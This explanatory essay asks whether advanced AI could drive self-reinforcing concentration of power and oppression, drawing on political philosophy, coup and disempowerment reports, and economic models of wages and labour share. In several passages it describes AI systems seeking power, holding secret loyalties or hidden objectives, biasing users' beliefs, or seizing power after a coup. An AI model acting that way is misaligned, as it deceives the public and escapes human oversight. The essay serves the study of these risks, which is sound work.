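# Could advanced AI drive runaway growth in new forms of supremacy and oppression?

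## What the question means and what would count as runaway growth

Highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) might let a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, gain power over everyone else and use it to gain more. The question is whether this process could reinforce itself and speed up, and whether it would create forms of supremacy and oppression that earlier societies did not have. Few authors phrase the question this way, but political philosophers, economists, historians and AI risk researchers each study part of it. No accepted theory combines their work.

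People are asking this question now because of what AI systems can do. In April 2024, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) wrote in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI already far exceeded human performance in several games, in predicting protein structure, and in producing text and images quickly. AI systems were also driving cars, trading stocks and operating military drones, though some of these were only prototypes. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how companies have since moved so fast that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy or out of date, and researchers write harder ones to replace them. Branford and Kraft distrust the scores, citing a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested, or no definition at all. That is a fair objection to large claims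 about "reasoning", but models do keep passing tests that were meant to be hard.

### Hierarchy, supremacy, domination, oppression

A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups or individuals in which those ranked higher have more power, resources or standing. Schools have a hierarchy in which teachers grade students, for example, and few people object to it. Supremacy is a kind of hierarchy in which the top group claims, and can enforce, a right to rank above the others, as in South Africa under apartheid. A group that claims this right but cannot enforce it does not have supremacy, and neither does a company that outsells its rivals without claiming any right over them.

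Discussions of domination usually start with the political philosopher Philip Pettit. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out his definition in three parts: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The most important word is "capacity", because one party can dominate another without ever interfering. Pettit counts a slave as unfree even if his kindly master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment. The slave will probably arrange his life so as not to provoke him. Pettit also holds that interference can occur without domination, as when someone locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard and the alcoholic is grateful. Bales makes a similar point with an honourable basketball coach, who has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because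 the coach directs their training with their consent and for their good.

Some philosophers reject this view and hold that a person is free as long as nobody actually interferes. For Pettit, a government that acquires the means to watch and punish everyone already dominates its citizens, even if it has never used them, whereas on the rival view the citizens are so far only at risk. Pettit's remedy is what he calls antipower, which is some way for the weaker party to hold the stronger to account.

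Oppression is systematic harm or constraint that falls on people as members of a group. It needs no tyrant. The political theorist Iris Marion Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, traces much of it to the ordinary practices of well-meaning societies, in which most people who keep it going are simply doing their jobs. She divides it into five "faces":

- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to another. In much of the world's farming, women produce goods that men take to market, and the men often keep all the income.
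- Marginalisation happens to people whom the system of labour cannot or will not use, such as older workers who lose their jobs and find no others. Young thinks it perhaps the most dangerous face, because it can expose a whole group to severe deprivation and even extermination.
- Powerlessness is the position of people who must take orders and rarely have the right to give any. Branford and Kraft put in this position the annotators who label data for AI companies under strict criteria and close supervision.
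- Cultural imperialism makes one group's experience the norm for all. Branford and Kraft's example is the way whole research communities came to measure "toxic" language with a single scoring tool and its particular idea of what is toxic.
- Violence includes the beating of a Black youth or the harassment of a gay man in the street.

Young also writes about domination, but Branford and Kraft explain that she means exclusion from the procedures by which a society makes its decisions. Pettit's definition covers a private master as well as a parliament that shuts people out. In his sense of domination, either domination or oppression can exist without the other. A kind master, for example, dominates people even if he never beats or overworks them. An economy that stops needing a class of workers may marginalise them even though no one person had the power, or the wish, to do so.

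### Why many ranks hold better than two

The Indian jurist and anti-caste campaigner B. R. Ambedkar, in *The Hindu and His Belief in Caste*, thought that a society with only two ranks would be weak, because the low would have no interest in the system and could combine to overthrow it. Caste has many ranks: Brahmins at the top, then Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras, and beneath them the people whom caste Hindus called Untouchables, today Dalits. Every rank resents those above it, but each rank except the lowest also has someone beneath it, and would rather put up with its superiors than see its inferiors rise to its own level.

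Ambedkar called this graded inequality, and his chief example was the Shudras. The law code of Manu forbade them to amass wealth and required them to serve the three higher groups, which should have made them allies of the Untouchables. But in *Problem of Isolation*, a later chapter of the same book, Ambedkar describes them as the "police force of the Brahmins", who committed the actual atrocities when an Untouchable broke a rule. He could also point to failed attempts to unite the lower groups, first by the Non-Brahmin Party between 1919 and 1935 and then by Communist organisers, who appealed to class.

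The philosopher Yarran Hominh (2024), in *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality*, applies the idea beyond caste and identifies two mechanisms. The middle ranks have a real but limited interest in preserving the hierarchy, because it keeps them above someone. People also turn their anger on a neighbouring group when they might have turned it on the whole system. Hominh's examples include skilled workers who guard their position against the unskilled, and the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of "honorary whites" in the United States, groups whose partial privileges soften the conflict between white and Black people. Hominh accepts that dividing society into two camps can be useful, because a slogan such as "the 1%" gives very different people a common target.

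Neither author compares how long graded and two-group hierarchies have lasted, so they offer a convincing mechanism supported by cases, but no measured regularity. The later persistence of untouchability in India does fit the mechanism. The constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, yet Hominh reports that people still widely practise it, and official statistics for 2020 counted over 50,000 caste crimes against Dalits and other groups outside the four castes, 9.3% more than in 2019. Such counts also vary with victims' willingness to report. Ambedkar had already explained that equal laws might change little because the officials who applied them believed in the old order.

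If this is right, the middle of a hierarchy deserves as much attention as its top. A ruler or company that used AI to enrich several ranks of supporters might meet less resistance than one that kept everything. Branford and Kraft do not use Ambedkar's term, but they describe a somewhat similar hierarchy already present in AI research, with a few rich laboratories at the top, then credentialed researchers who compete on tests that others set, then annotators on low and unstable pay.

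### Who might stand over whom

People may use AI to gain power over other people. Bales mentions that a group of humans could use AI systems to seize power, disempowering all other humans. Hamilton thinks a milder version already exists in the influence technology companies have over users and elections through advertising and social media.

AI systems may also gain power over people, which is Bales's main subject. He examines the argument that AI systems with goals might seek money, technology and political influence, because these help with almost any goal. If the systems were numerous, very capable and already at work in armies and economies, they might succeed. Bales distinguishes three losses that could follow. People might fall under illegitimate power, which he too calls domination. They might lose the capacity to build decent lives, including the ability to secure food and shelter.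 Humanity might also lose its influence over where civilisation goes. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the danger. He concludes that the most radical losses would require an extremely large and so far speculative rise in AI power.

The last pair reverses the roles, with people dominating AI systems. This matters morally only if some of those systems are digital minds, meaning computer systems that may have experiences or interests of their own.

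These pairs can be hard to tell apart in practice. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm cannot be a master because it has no will of its own, and that it removes officials' discretion, along with the effects of bad moods and hunger on their judgement. But they add that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decision. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply pass on the will of the people who made it, and its owner may hold the power that the machine appears to hold.

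### Gain

A feedback loop is a process whose result strengthens or weakens its own cause. Its gain is how much advantage each unit of advantage produces in the next round, after losses to opposition. A round might be a budget year, an election or a generation of AI models.

Runaway growth requires a gain that stays above 1 until some outside limit ends the process. With a gain of 1.2, one unit of advantage brings 1.2 units, those bring 1.44, and the tenth round brings 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, units. With a gain of 0.8, one unit brings 0.8, then 0.64, and the tenth round brings only about 0.1. The total, including the first unit, approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. A fivefold effect may do great harm, but the growth dies out on its own.

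So opponents can stop an advantage from growing without eliminating it. If each unit would bring 1.5 without resistance, opponents who undo a fifth of that leave 1.2, and opponents who undo two fifths leave 0.9.

The gain can change from round to round, so the same starting advantage can develop in quite different ways. The table gives the size of an advantage that starts at 1.

| Gain in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
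|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.2 (steady exponential growth) | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 1.2 at first, then 0.02 higher each round (accelerating growth) | 2.9 | 12.6 | 676 |
| 1.2 at first, then 0.02 lower each round until it reaches 1 (growth that levels off) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always 0.8 (dying out) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With a constant gain of 1.2, the advantage doubles about every 3.8 rounds, however large it has become. With a rising gain, each doubling takes less time than the one before. After five rounds the three growing cases are still close together, so anyone with rough measurements of a few rounds would struggle to tell which case they were in. Bales describes two loops that might speed up AI itself: AI tools that help build better AI (AI R&D automation), and profits that pay for more research. He adds that diminishing returns could undermine both, which would put them in the third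 row.

Better AI is not the same as more power over others. Power depends largely on a group's share of resources, and a share cannot exceed 100%. If a group that holds 10% of some resource multiplies its holding by 1.2 every round, and everyone else does the same, the group has 6.2 times as much after ten rounds but still holds 10%. Its share rises only if its holding grows faster than everyone else's. If the ratio between its holding and everyone else's starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, its share rises from 10% to 41% after ten rounds, 81% after twenty and 96% after thirty, then levels off because there is little left to take.

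For shares, "runaway" means tipping towards near-total control. There is a true tipping point when a group's gain depends on its share. While the group is small, its rivals may be able to form an alliance and hold its gain below 1. Once it can buy them off or frighten them, its gain passes 1 and its share grows towards near-total control. Graded inequality would lower the share at which this happens, because the middle ranks would not join the alliance.

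This treats power as one divisible quantity, which is a simplification, because harm can grow even when shares of power hardly change. Young, drawing on the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, observes that exploited workers lose more power than their employers gain, because they also lose control of their work and some of their self-respect.

### Four tests

Four questions separate runaway growth in domination or oppression from ordinary success, and a process can pass some and fail others:

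1. Does the loop close, so that the power gained really does help to gain more?
2. Does it outrun opposition?
3. Does it produce domination or oppression, and not only wealth?
4. Is the result a new form, or more of an old one?

Competition over AI benchmarks is a small test case. Branford and Kraft argue that top scores bring laboratories prestige, trust and influence, that these rewards concentrate in rich laboratories as costs rise, and that these laboratories do much to shape the system of testing. The process feeds itself only if the rewards lead to better scores in the next round, which is plausible because money buys computing power and engineers. It is much less clear whether the leaders outrun their opposition. Anyone may publish a rival benchmark, old ones soon fall out of use, and Branford and Kraft do not estimate how far a lead grows from one round to the next. A lead that merely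 persists has a gain of about 1. Similarly, Ambedkar explains how caste preserves itself as a hierarchy, which is not yet growth. It may still amount to lock-in, a state that has become very hard for anyone to reverse.

Branford and Kraft argue that four of Young's five faces of oppression apply, all but violence, and do not address domination. Their case is stronger for the annotators than for the researchers, who, they admit, resemble the privileged side of Young's division between professionals and nonprofessionals. A laboratory would meet this test if it could shut people out of work or public life at will without answering to anyone, but not if it only grew rich.

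Newness is the hardest of the four to judge. Hamilton holds that AI has already created "a new form of unfreedom". One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise for his partner. The shopper adjusts to a power he cannot hold to account, much as a slave adjusts to a kindly master. Pettit's 1996 definition already fits this case, though the power now reaches further and any one state has more difficulty controlling a multinational company. This looks like an old relation on a larger scale. A stronger candidate for a new form would be a ruling group that was not human, or a human one that no longer needed anybody in the Shudras' position because machines did the enforcing.

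## Arguments that power gained through AI brings more power

Writers who worry about AI and power mostly describe three feedback loops. A developer may use its AI to build better AI and get further ahead of its rivals. A ruler may use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers he once depended on, leaving fewer people able to refuse him. And whoever runs the systems people rely on for news and advice may make it harder for them to see what is happening and act together. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers all three. Most of these arguments concern AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Nobody can observe a world with such AI yet, so the arguments rest on reasoning, historical comparison and a little arithmetic.

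### A developer pulls ahead

The capability loop begins when a developer has AI that does AI research about as well as its human staff. The developer runs many copies, which find improvements faster than the staff could. The improved AI is better at research, so the next improvements come sooner. The developer also earns more money from the improved AI and uses it to buy more computing power. Researchers call a very fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

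For the loop to give one developer power over everyone else, four things have to be true:

1. AI can do the whole job of AI research, or enough of it that people no longer set the pace.
2. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the remaining problems slow it down.
3. Rivals cannot copy the improvements, or make the same ones soon afterwards.
4. Better AI brings money, weapons or influence that the rivals lack.

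*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a detailed case for fast growth. According to the paper, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation that developers used to train notable AI models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three a year, though that figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The three factors multiply to more than thirtyfold a year.

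Rapid growth in AI's research effort makes little difference while AI does only a tiny part of the world's research. Suppose human effort is 100 and grows by 5% a year, while AI's effort is 1 and grows tenfold a year. Total effort is 101 now, 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,116 after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such growth would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

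That would make everyone's AI better, but it wouldn't necessarily leave one developer dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model in a footnote to show how a small lead could widen. Two economies grow along the same accelerating curve, E(t) = e^(t²), with one of them a unit of time ahead. The leader is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 2.7 times at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. Its share of their combined output rises from 73% to 95% and then to 99%. The lead widens in this model only because the growth rate keeps rising. On an ordinary exponential curve, E(t) = e^t, the same head start would keep the leader 2.7 times as large forever.

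But the follower in the model never falls further behind in time, because it reaches every level exactly one unit after the leader. If the unit is three months, the follower has in April what the leader had in January. The widening ratio matters if the leader can use those three months to do something the follower cannot later undo.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader might buy up critical minerals and the best sites for generating power, file patents on an enormous scale, or help write regulations that suit it. 80,000 Hours also considers whether a country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a firm with a temporary monopoly on AI that replaced this labour might earn trillions. No company today takes in even 1% of world output. But to outgrow everyone else, an actor would have to start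 with more than half of world output, give up the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that a faction inside it might later outgrow the rest of it. 80,000 Hours calls this route speculative.

### Would the growth last?

The best-known philosophical attack on this kind of growth is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants that AI may reach the human level, but denies that self-improving AI would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if its intelligence doubled every two years, he points out, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence.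 He cites a famous 1960 model of population growth that implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years between 1971 and 2014, but only by adding enough labour and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would run into the same trouble as human ones, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

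This argument is persuasive, but the example of chips can support either side. Chip progress continued for four decades because research effort grew faster than the problems got harder. In the capability loop, AI would provide the extra researchers itself. The loop has a gain above 1 only if the research effort again grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and neither Thorstad's examples nor the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* establish whether it would. Developers already use AI for part of their research, so measurement can begin to answer this question.

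Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold. Improving AI takes energy, minerals and factories as well as ideas. Physical limits matter too, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These points count heavily against Bostrom's curve but much less against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because a century of progress in ten years is only a tenfold speed-up.

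His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains in performance at best in chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas. But whether gains look linear depends on how performance is measured. In chess, every additional 400 rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Those odds may be the more relevant measure for a question about power.

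The evidence since Thorstad wrote varies in kind but points in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of very hard science questions, and that by 2025 they outscored people with or studying for doctorates in the field. This is fast progress, but a test capped at 100% can't show whether intelligence is growing linearly, exponentially or in some other way.

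So Thorstad's objection seems right about godlike machines but much less decisive about a temporary lead. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. AI researchers disagree about how likely an explosion is. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

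### Rivals a few months behind

If several AI developers stay close in capability, none can exploit a lead for long. Customers can switch between companies, and all of them get access to better AI, which might even out differences in ability between people. 80,000 Hours thinks the number of leading developers could grow if progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on how much computation a model uses when it answers.

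Close competition may also lead to centralization, since a closer race plausibly strengthens the case for combining rival projects. In a fictional scenario in the same profile, a US company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029, with rivals in the United States and China only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all American AI development into one secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council generates economic models that predict collapse and victory for China, and he gives up.

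### Rulers who need fewer people

The cooperation loop requires AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but not an intelligence explosion or even a leading developer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. People influence a government explicitly by voting, but also just by being necessary to it. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to apply the law, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Those people can refuse an order, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Large projects and companies have the same weakness. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, as 80,000 Hours notes.

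Suppose a ruler replaces some of these people with AI. The people he has replaced can no longer threaten to stop work, so they have less power to resist the next replacement. With each round, the ruler depends on fewer people. For example, suppose a government stops functioning if 30% of its work stops. While people do all the work, three in ten of them can halt it by refusing to work. If machines do half the work, six in ten of the remaining people must refuse. If machines do four-fifths, the government keeps functioning even if every human employee refuses.

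That arithmetic works only if all work is interchangeable, and it isn't. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, though here they help the people against the ruler. If only a few engineers can repair the drones or keep the computers running, a handful of refusals may stop everything, and automation gives those engineers more power than they had before. The ruler may therefore gain little security from replacing most people unless he also replaces the few he still depends on, or pays them so well that they never refuse.

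#### The sudden version

A small group with obedient AI might take over a government quickly. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even an established democracy would not be immune. They name three sources of danger: an institution's AI workforce might be loyal to its leader personally, AI systems might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people might have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities.

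These arguments start from the premise, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* puts it, that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Even a coup carried out by a few soldiers relies on most of the army staying in its barracks. 80,000 Hours mentions that sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination problem. Most soldiers do nothing because each thinks that the others will do nothing, or is unsure what is happening and doesn't want bloodshed. These soldiers could still choose to intervene, and replacing them with an automated army would remove that choice.

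Coups almost never happen in mature democracies at present, partly because soldiers are willing to refuse, but courts, elections and the habits of officials also matter. The report's argument is strongest where AI replaces people in several of these institutions at once. As for secret loyalties, researchers have already trained AI models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes the examples so far as very basic and easy to detect. It doubts that detection would stay easy if one company's AI became much more sophisticated than anything the inspectors had.

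#### The slow version

The cooperation loop can work without anyone planning it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the slow version the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that are rich in oil or minerals but do little for their ordinary citizens. A government that lives on oil money (a "rentier state") has less reason to educate its people, because its income doesn't depend on their work. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine predict that governments and companies with AI labour would face the same incentive with much higher stakes, and would stop spending on schools and wages because they would get no return. Drago includes welfare for the unemployed in this prediction.

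When people receive less education, they become less productive, which leaves even less reason to invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues think this cycle could start before AI can do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to spend years on training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people becomes a reason to use AI.

The comparison with oil states is useful, but it doesn't prove that a country with AI wealth would go the same way. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and remained one, and its citizens could use their votes to claim a share of the oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the vote is itself at risk when nobody in power needs the voters. They think the implicit pressure of being needed may matter more than elections do. They don't measure the effect of either, and separating the two would be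 hard because rich democracies have nearly always had both elections and a need for their citizens. Economists have modeled this bargain between rulers and the people they need, and historians still argue over how far mass armies helped people win the vote.

### Those who would resist, and those who would be afraid

Most people and groups with power today would be worse off if AI concentrated power in fewer hands, and they have many ways to resist. 80,000 Hours counts the electorate, civil society and the media among these groups, and thinks the usual regulatory response might be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent the worst abuses.

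The objection is strong when the person attempting to take over a country is an outsider, such as the head of a company, but weaker when it is a president or a general, who is already inside the institutions that would have to resist. Forethought names presidents and generals among the people most likely to attempt a takeover. Some powerful people might also accept the new order if it gave them a good place in it, like the middle ranks in Ambedkar's account of caste. People can only resist what they can see, which is why the information loop matters so much to the other two loops.

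Fear of the AI itself might also hold a power-seeker back. If AI systems don't reliably pursue the goals their makers want (researchers call such systems misaligned), companies will deploy fewer of them, and anyone planning to seize power with their help must worry that the systems will keep it for themselves. This seems a real deterrent to a careful person. But a reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* objected that a plotter who goes ahead anyway has to trust AI with the seizure of power and can't easily use people to watch over it. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, the coup will have brought it most of the way to taking power itself. Distrust would then prevent coups by cautious people but not by reckless ones, and the winner might not be human. Competition between countries may also lead armies to deploy systems they don't fully trust.

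### Control over what people know

80,000 Hours calls its third mechanism epistemic interference, meaning interference with people's ability to understand their situation. As events speed up, people come to depend on AI for news and advice. The company that supplies the AI can tilt that advice in its own favour, whether deliberately or because nobody thought about how the training might skew it. Its customers then object less to policies that make the company richer and more central, which leads more people to depend on its advice. In the Apex story, citizens ask their personal AI advisers whether the big merger is a good idea, and the advisers, which are supplied by the two merging companies, tell them it is.

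The people in charge can achieve a good deal without persuading anyone. They can keep their AI projects secret. If they alone have the best AI and the most computing power, they may also be the only ones who understand what is happening quickly enough to act on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world already spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda. AI might let anyone argue for a falsehood with the skill of a team of lawyers and lobbyists. But AI can also check facts and make forecasts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its overall effect on people's reasoning to be positive. People may also learn to distrust what they read, as they have begun to do with faked images. Experiments can test how well AI persuades people in a single conversation, but it is much harder to test how a society changes after ten years of talking to the same few AI advisers.

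Widespread distrust would be a poor defence in any case. Citizens of a country full of false coup rumours may sensibly learn to ignore them, and then ignore a real coup when it starts. By Singh's account, plotters benefit from doubt about what is going on and what others will do, so they could succeed without anyone believing their lies, as long as nobody believes the truth in time.

This is still the weakest of the three loops, at least by itself. 80,000 Hours says that it is the least studied and would probably not lead to extreme concentration alone. It also depends on the advisers sharing a bias. If a rival company or a public broadcaster runs its own AI and would benefit from exposing that bias, the loop's gain may well fall below 1.

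### How the loops feed one another

The sociologist Michael Mann divided social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. People who have one kind can use it to gain some of the others. A rich man can pay for a politician's campaign, and a general can seize a mine. But Mann thought the four only partly overlap, which is one reason nobody has ever held all of them. Billionaires don't usually command armies, for example, and generals depend on taxes that other people pay.

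AI could increase the overlap, because the same asset would supply all four. A government that needs AI workers for its offices, economy and drones may end up getting them all from whoever has the best models.

| Source of power | Whose cooperation it has needed | How AI might weaken their hold | What it could buy next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Writers, teachers, clergy | AI produces and selects what people read | Votes, obedience, customers |
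| Economic | Workers, consumers | AI does the work and makes the purchasing decisions | Lobbying, media, weapons |
| Military | Soldiers, officers | Machines follow orders that people might refuse | Territory, office, resources |
| Political | Officials, judges, taxpayers | AI drafts and applies the law, and AI profits pay the taxes | Favourable laws, contracts, secrecy |

Links between the three loops could produce runaway growth even if no loop would run away alone. Suppose that each loop by itself multiplies an advantage by 0.8 per round, so the advantage dies out. Suppose also that each unit of advantage in one loop adds 0.15 units to each of the other two per round. If all three start at 1, each is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1 per round and reaches 2.6 after ten rounds. If the links add only 0.05, the multiplier is 0.9 and all three still die out. These numbers are invented,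 and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that runaway growth may be possible even if there is a sound objection to each loop taken separately.

One kind of power can also limit another. Governments tax and break up companies, newspapers expose governments, and consumers boycott firms. People usually count on these checks, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the checks don't inherently favor human interests. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes, the same channels through which the public might have restrained it.

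They also describe how protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI takes most jobs, the obvious answer is for the state to tax the AI companies and give people an income. That solves their economic problem, at least for a while. But people whose taxes used to fund the government would now depend on its payments, so they would lose leverage over the government while it gained leverage over them. Something similar could happen if the state tried to protect people from harmful AI content by deciding what they may see. Redistribution may still be worthwhile, since the alternative may be poverty, but the people who receive the money would need a secure legal right to it and some way of enforcing that right.

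### Why it might be hard to undo

Past tyrannies have ended through strikes and uprisings, infighting after the dictator's death, or foreign invasion. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could prevent tyrannies from ending in any of these ways, which would amount to lock-in.

If machines do the work and the fighting, a general strike has no force and an uprising has little chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters, though they also think better surveillance might catch people plotting a coup.

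AI might also help a regime survive its ruler's death. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly, but the people who apply them change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that the officials would never change either. Whether this prevents a fight over the succession depends on what the AI is loyal to. If it obeys whoever holds the office, the ruler's sons and generals have as much reason as ever to fight over it. If it serves the ruler's values and takes no new orders, they have nothing to fight over, but no living person is in charge, and any mistake in those values would be permanent too.

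If one country came to dominate the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals left. Rivals may also become harmless if AI allows states to make promises they can't later break, because two tyrannies could then bind themselves never to interfere with each other. In a worse variant described by 80,000 Hours, one state could use threats to make the others recognise its regime permanently. A country with a temporary lead might also claim resources in space and hold them indefinitely, but 80,000 Hours is unsure that going first would bring any lasting advantage there.

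These exits don't close at the same time. A government could protect itself from labor strikes with AI that many countries have. To protect itself from foreign rivals, it would need either binding treaties or a huge and lasting lead in capability, and all of Thorstad's doubts apply to such a lead. The more likely danger may therefore be a regime that its own people can't remove but outsiders still could. Drago and Laine warn of a less dramatic outcome, in which today's power structures become "permanent and frozen". Even in a country without a dictator, a rich family could stay at the top for good if nobody else could rise by working.

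### Would a secure ruler oppress anyone?

80,000 Hours considers several reasons why a ruler whom nobody could ever remove might be less oppressive, and finds none of them very convincing. Dictators imprison their critics largely out of fear, so a ruler who was safe from removal would have less reason for censorship or torture. AI might also make the world so rich that he could keep everyone in luxury while giving up almost nothing himself. It's even possible that he would have taken power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race. But spite and fanaticism don't depend on fear, people who seize power are often the wrong people to have it, and a ruler who can't be removed has no particular reason to keep his promises. The profile cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

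Even a generous ruler of this kind would dominate his subjects, like Pettit's kindly master. Whether he also oppressed them would depend on his choices. Security would give him one less motive for cruelty, but it would also free him from needing people, which was the main reason cruelty used to harm his own interests.

The harm might also arise without a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable and the economy grows, but their share of influence over it gradually falls towards zero. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses can outbid most people for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary people struggle to afford necessities even though the world is very rich. This would be close to marginalisation in Young's sense, except that it could affect nearly everyone.

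In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that concentrated power does not by itself establish either a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control. Anyone who claims more has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The three loops explain part of this, namely how soldiers lose the power to refuse and voters lose the ability to see what they are voting on, but not how quickly it happens. Concentration may also have benefits. A developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously and is unsure whether concentration would make the other dangers of AI better or worse on balance. It replies that regulation and agreements between countries might bring the same benefits without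 giving anyone that much power, and that a struggle to become the only developer left could be the most dangerous race of all.

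## Economic models of wealth, wages and the bargaining power of workers

If governments and companies come to need fewer people, people may lose both income and the power to demand a share of it. Some economic models describe how income divides between workers and the owners of machines, or how fast the wealth gap between them grows. Another covers how much a ruling group has to give away to avoid a revolt. Most of the numbers below are made up for illustration, because nobody has data from an economy in which AI does most of the work.

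### How easily machines replace people

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, companies and other assets. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

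What AI does to these shares depends mainly on how easily firms can substitute machines for workers. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *The Future of Work and Capital*, uses a version with several kinds of capital and labour. With one of each, it is

Y = A [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p), with σ = 1/(1 − p)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and a is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labour when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2.

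If workers and machines each earn what they add to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is (a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)ᵖ. When σ is above 1, p is positive, so adding machines raises the owners' share. When σ is below 1, p is negative, so adding machines lowers it.

Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, and the number of machines then grows sixteenfold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

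| σ | Output | Wages | Labour share afterwards | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 2.6 | 96% | 49% |
| 1 | × 3.0 | × 3.0 | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | × 4.8 | × 2.2 | 27% | 15% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | × 7.0 | unchanged | 9% | 4% |

In the top row, human work is a bottleneck. Even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only two-thirds, and nearly all the income would go to workers. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of the machines to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If the oasis owners dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less.

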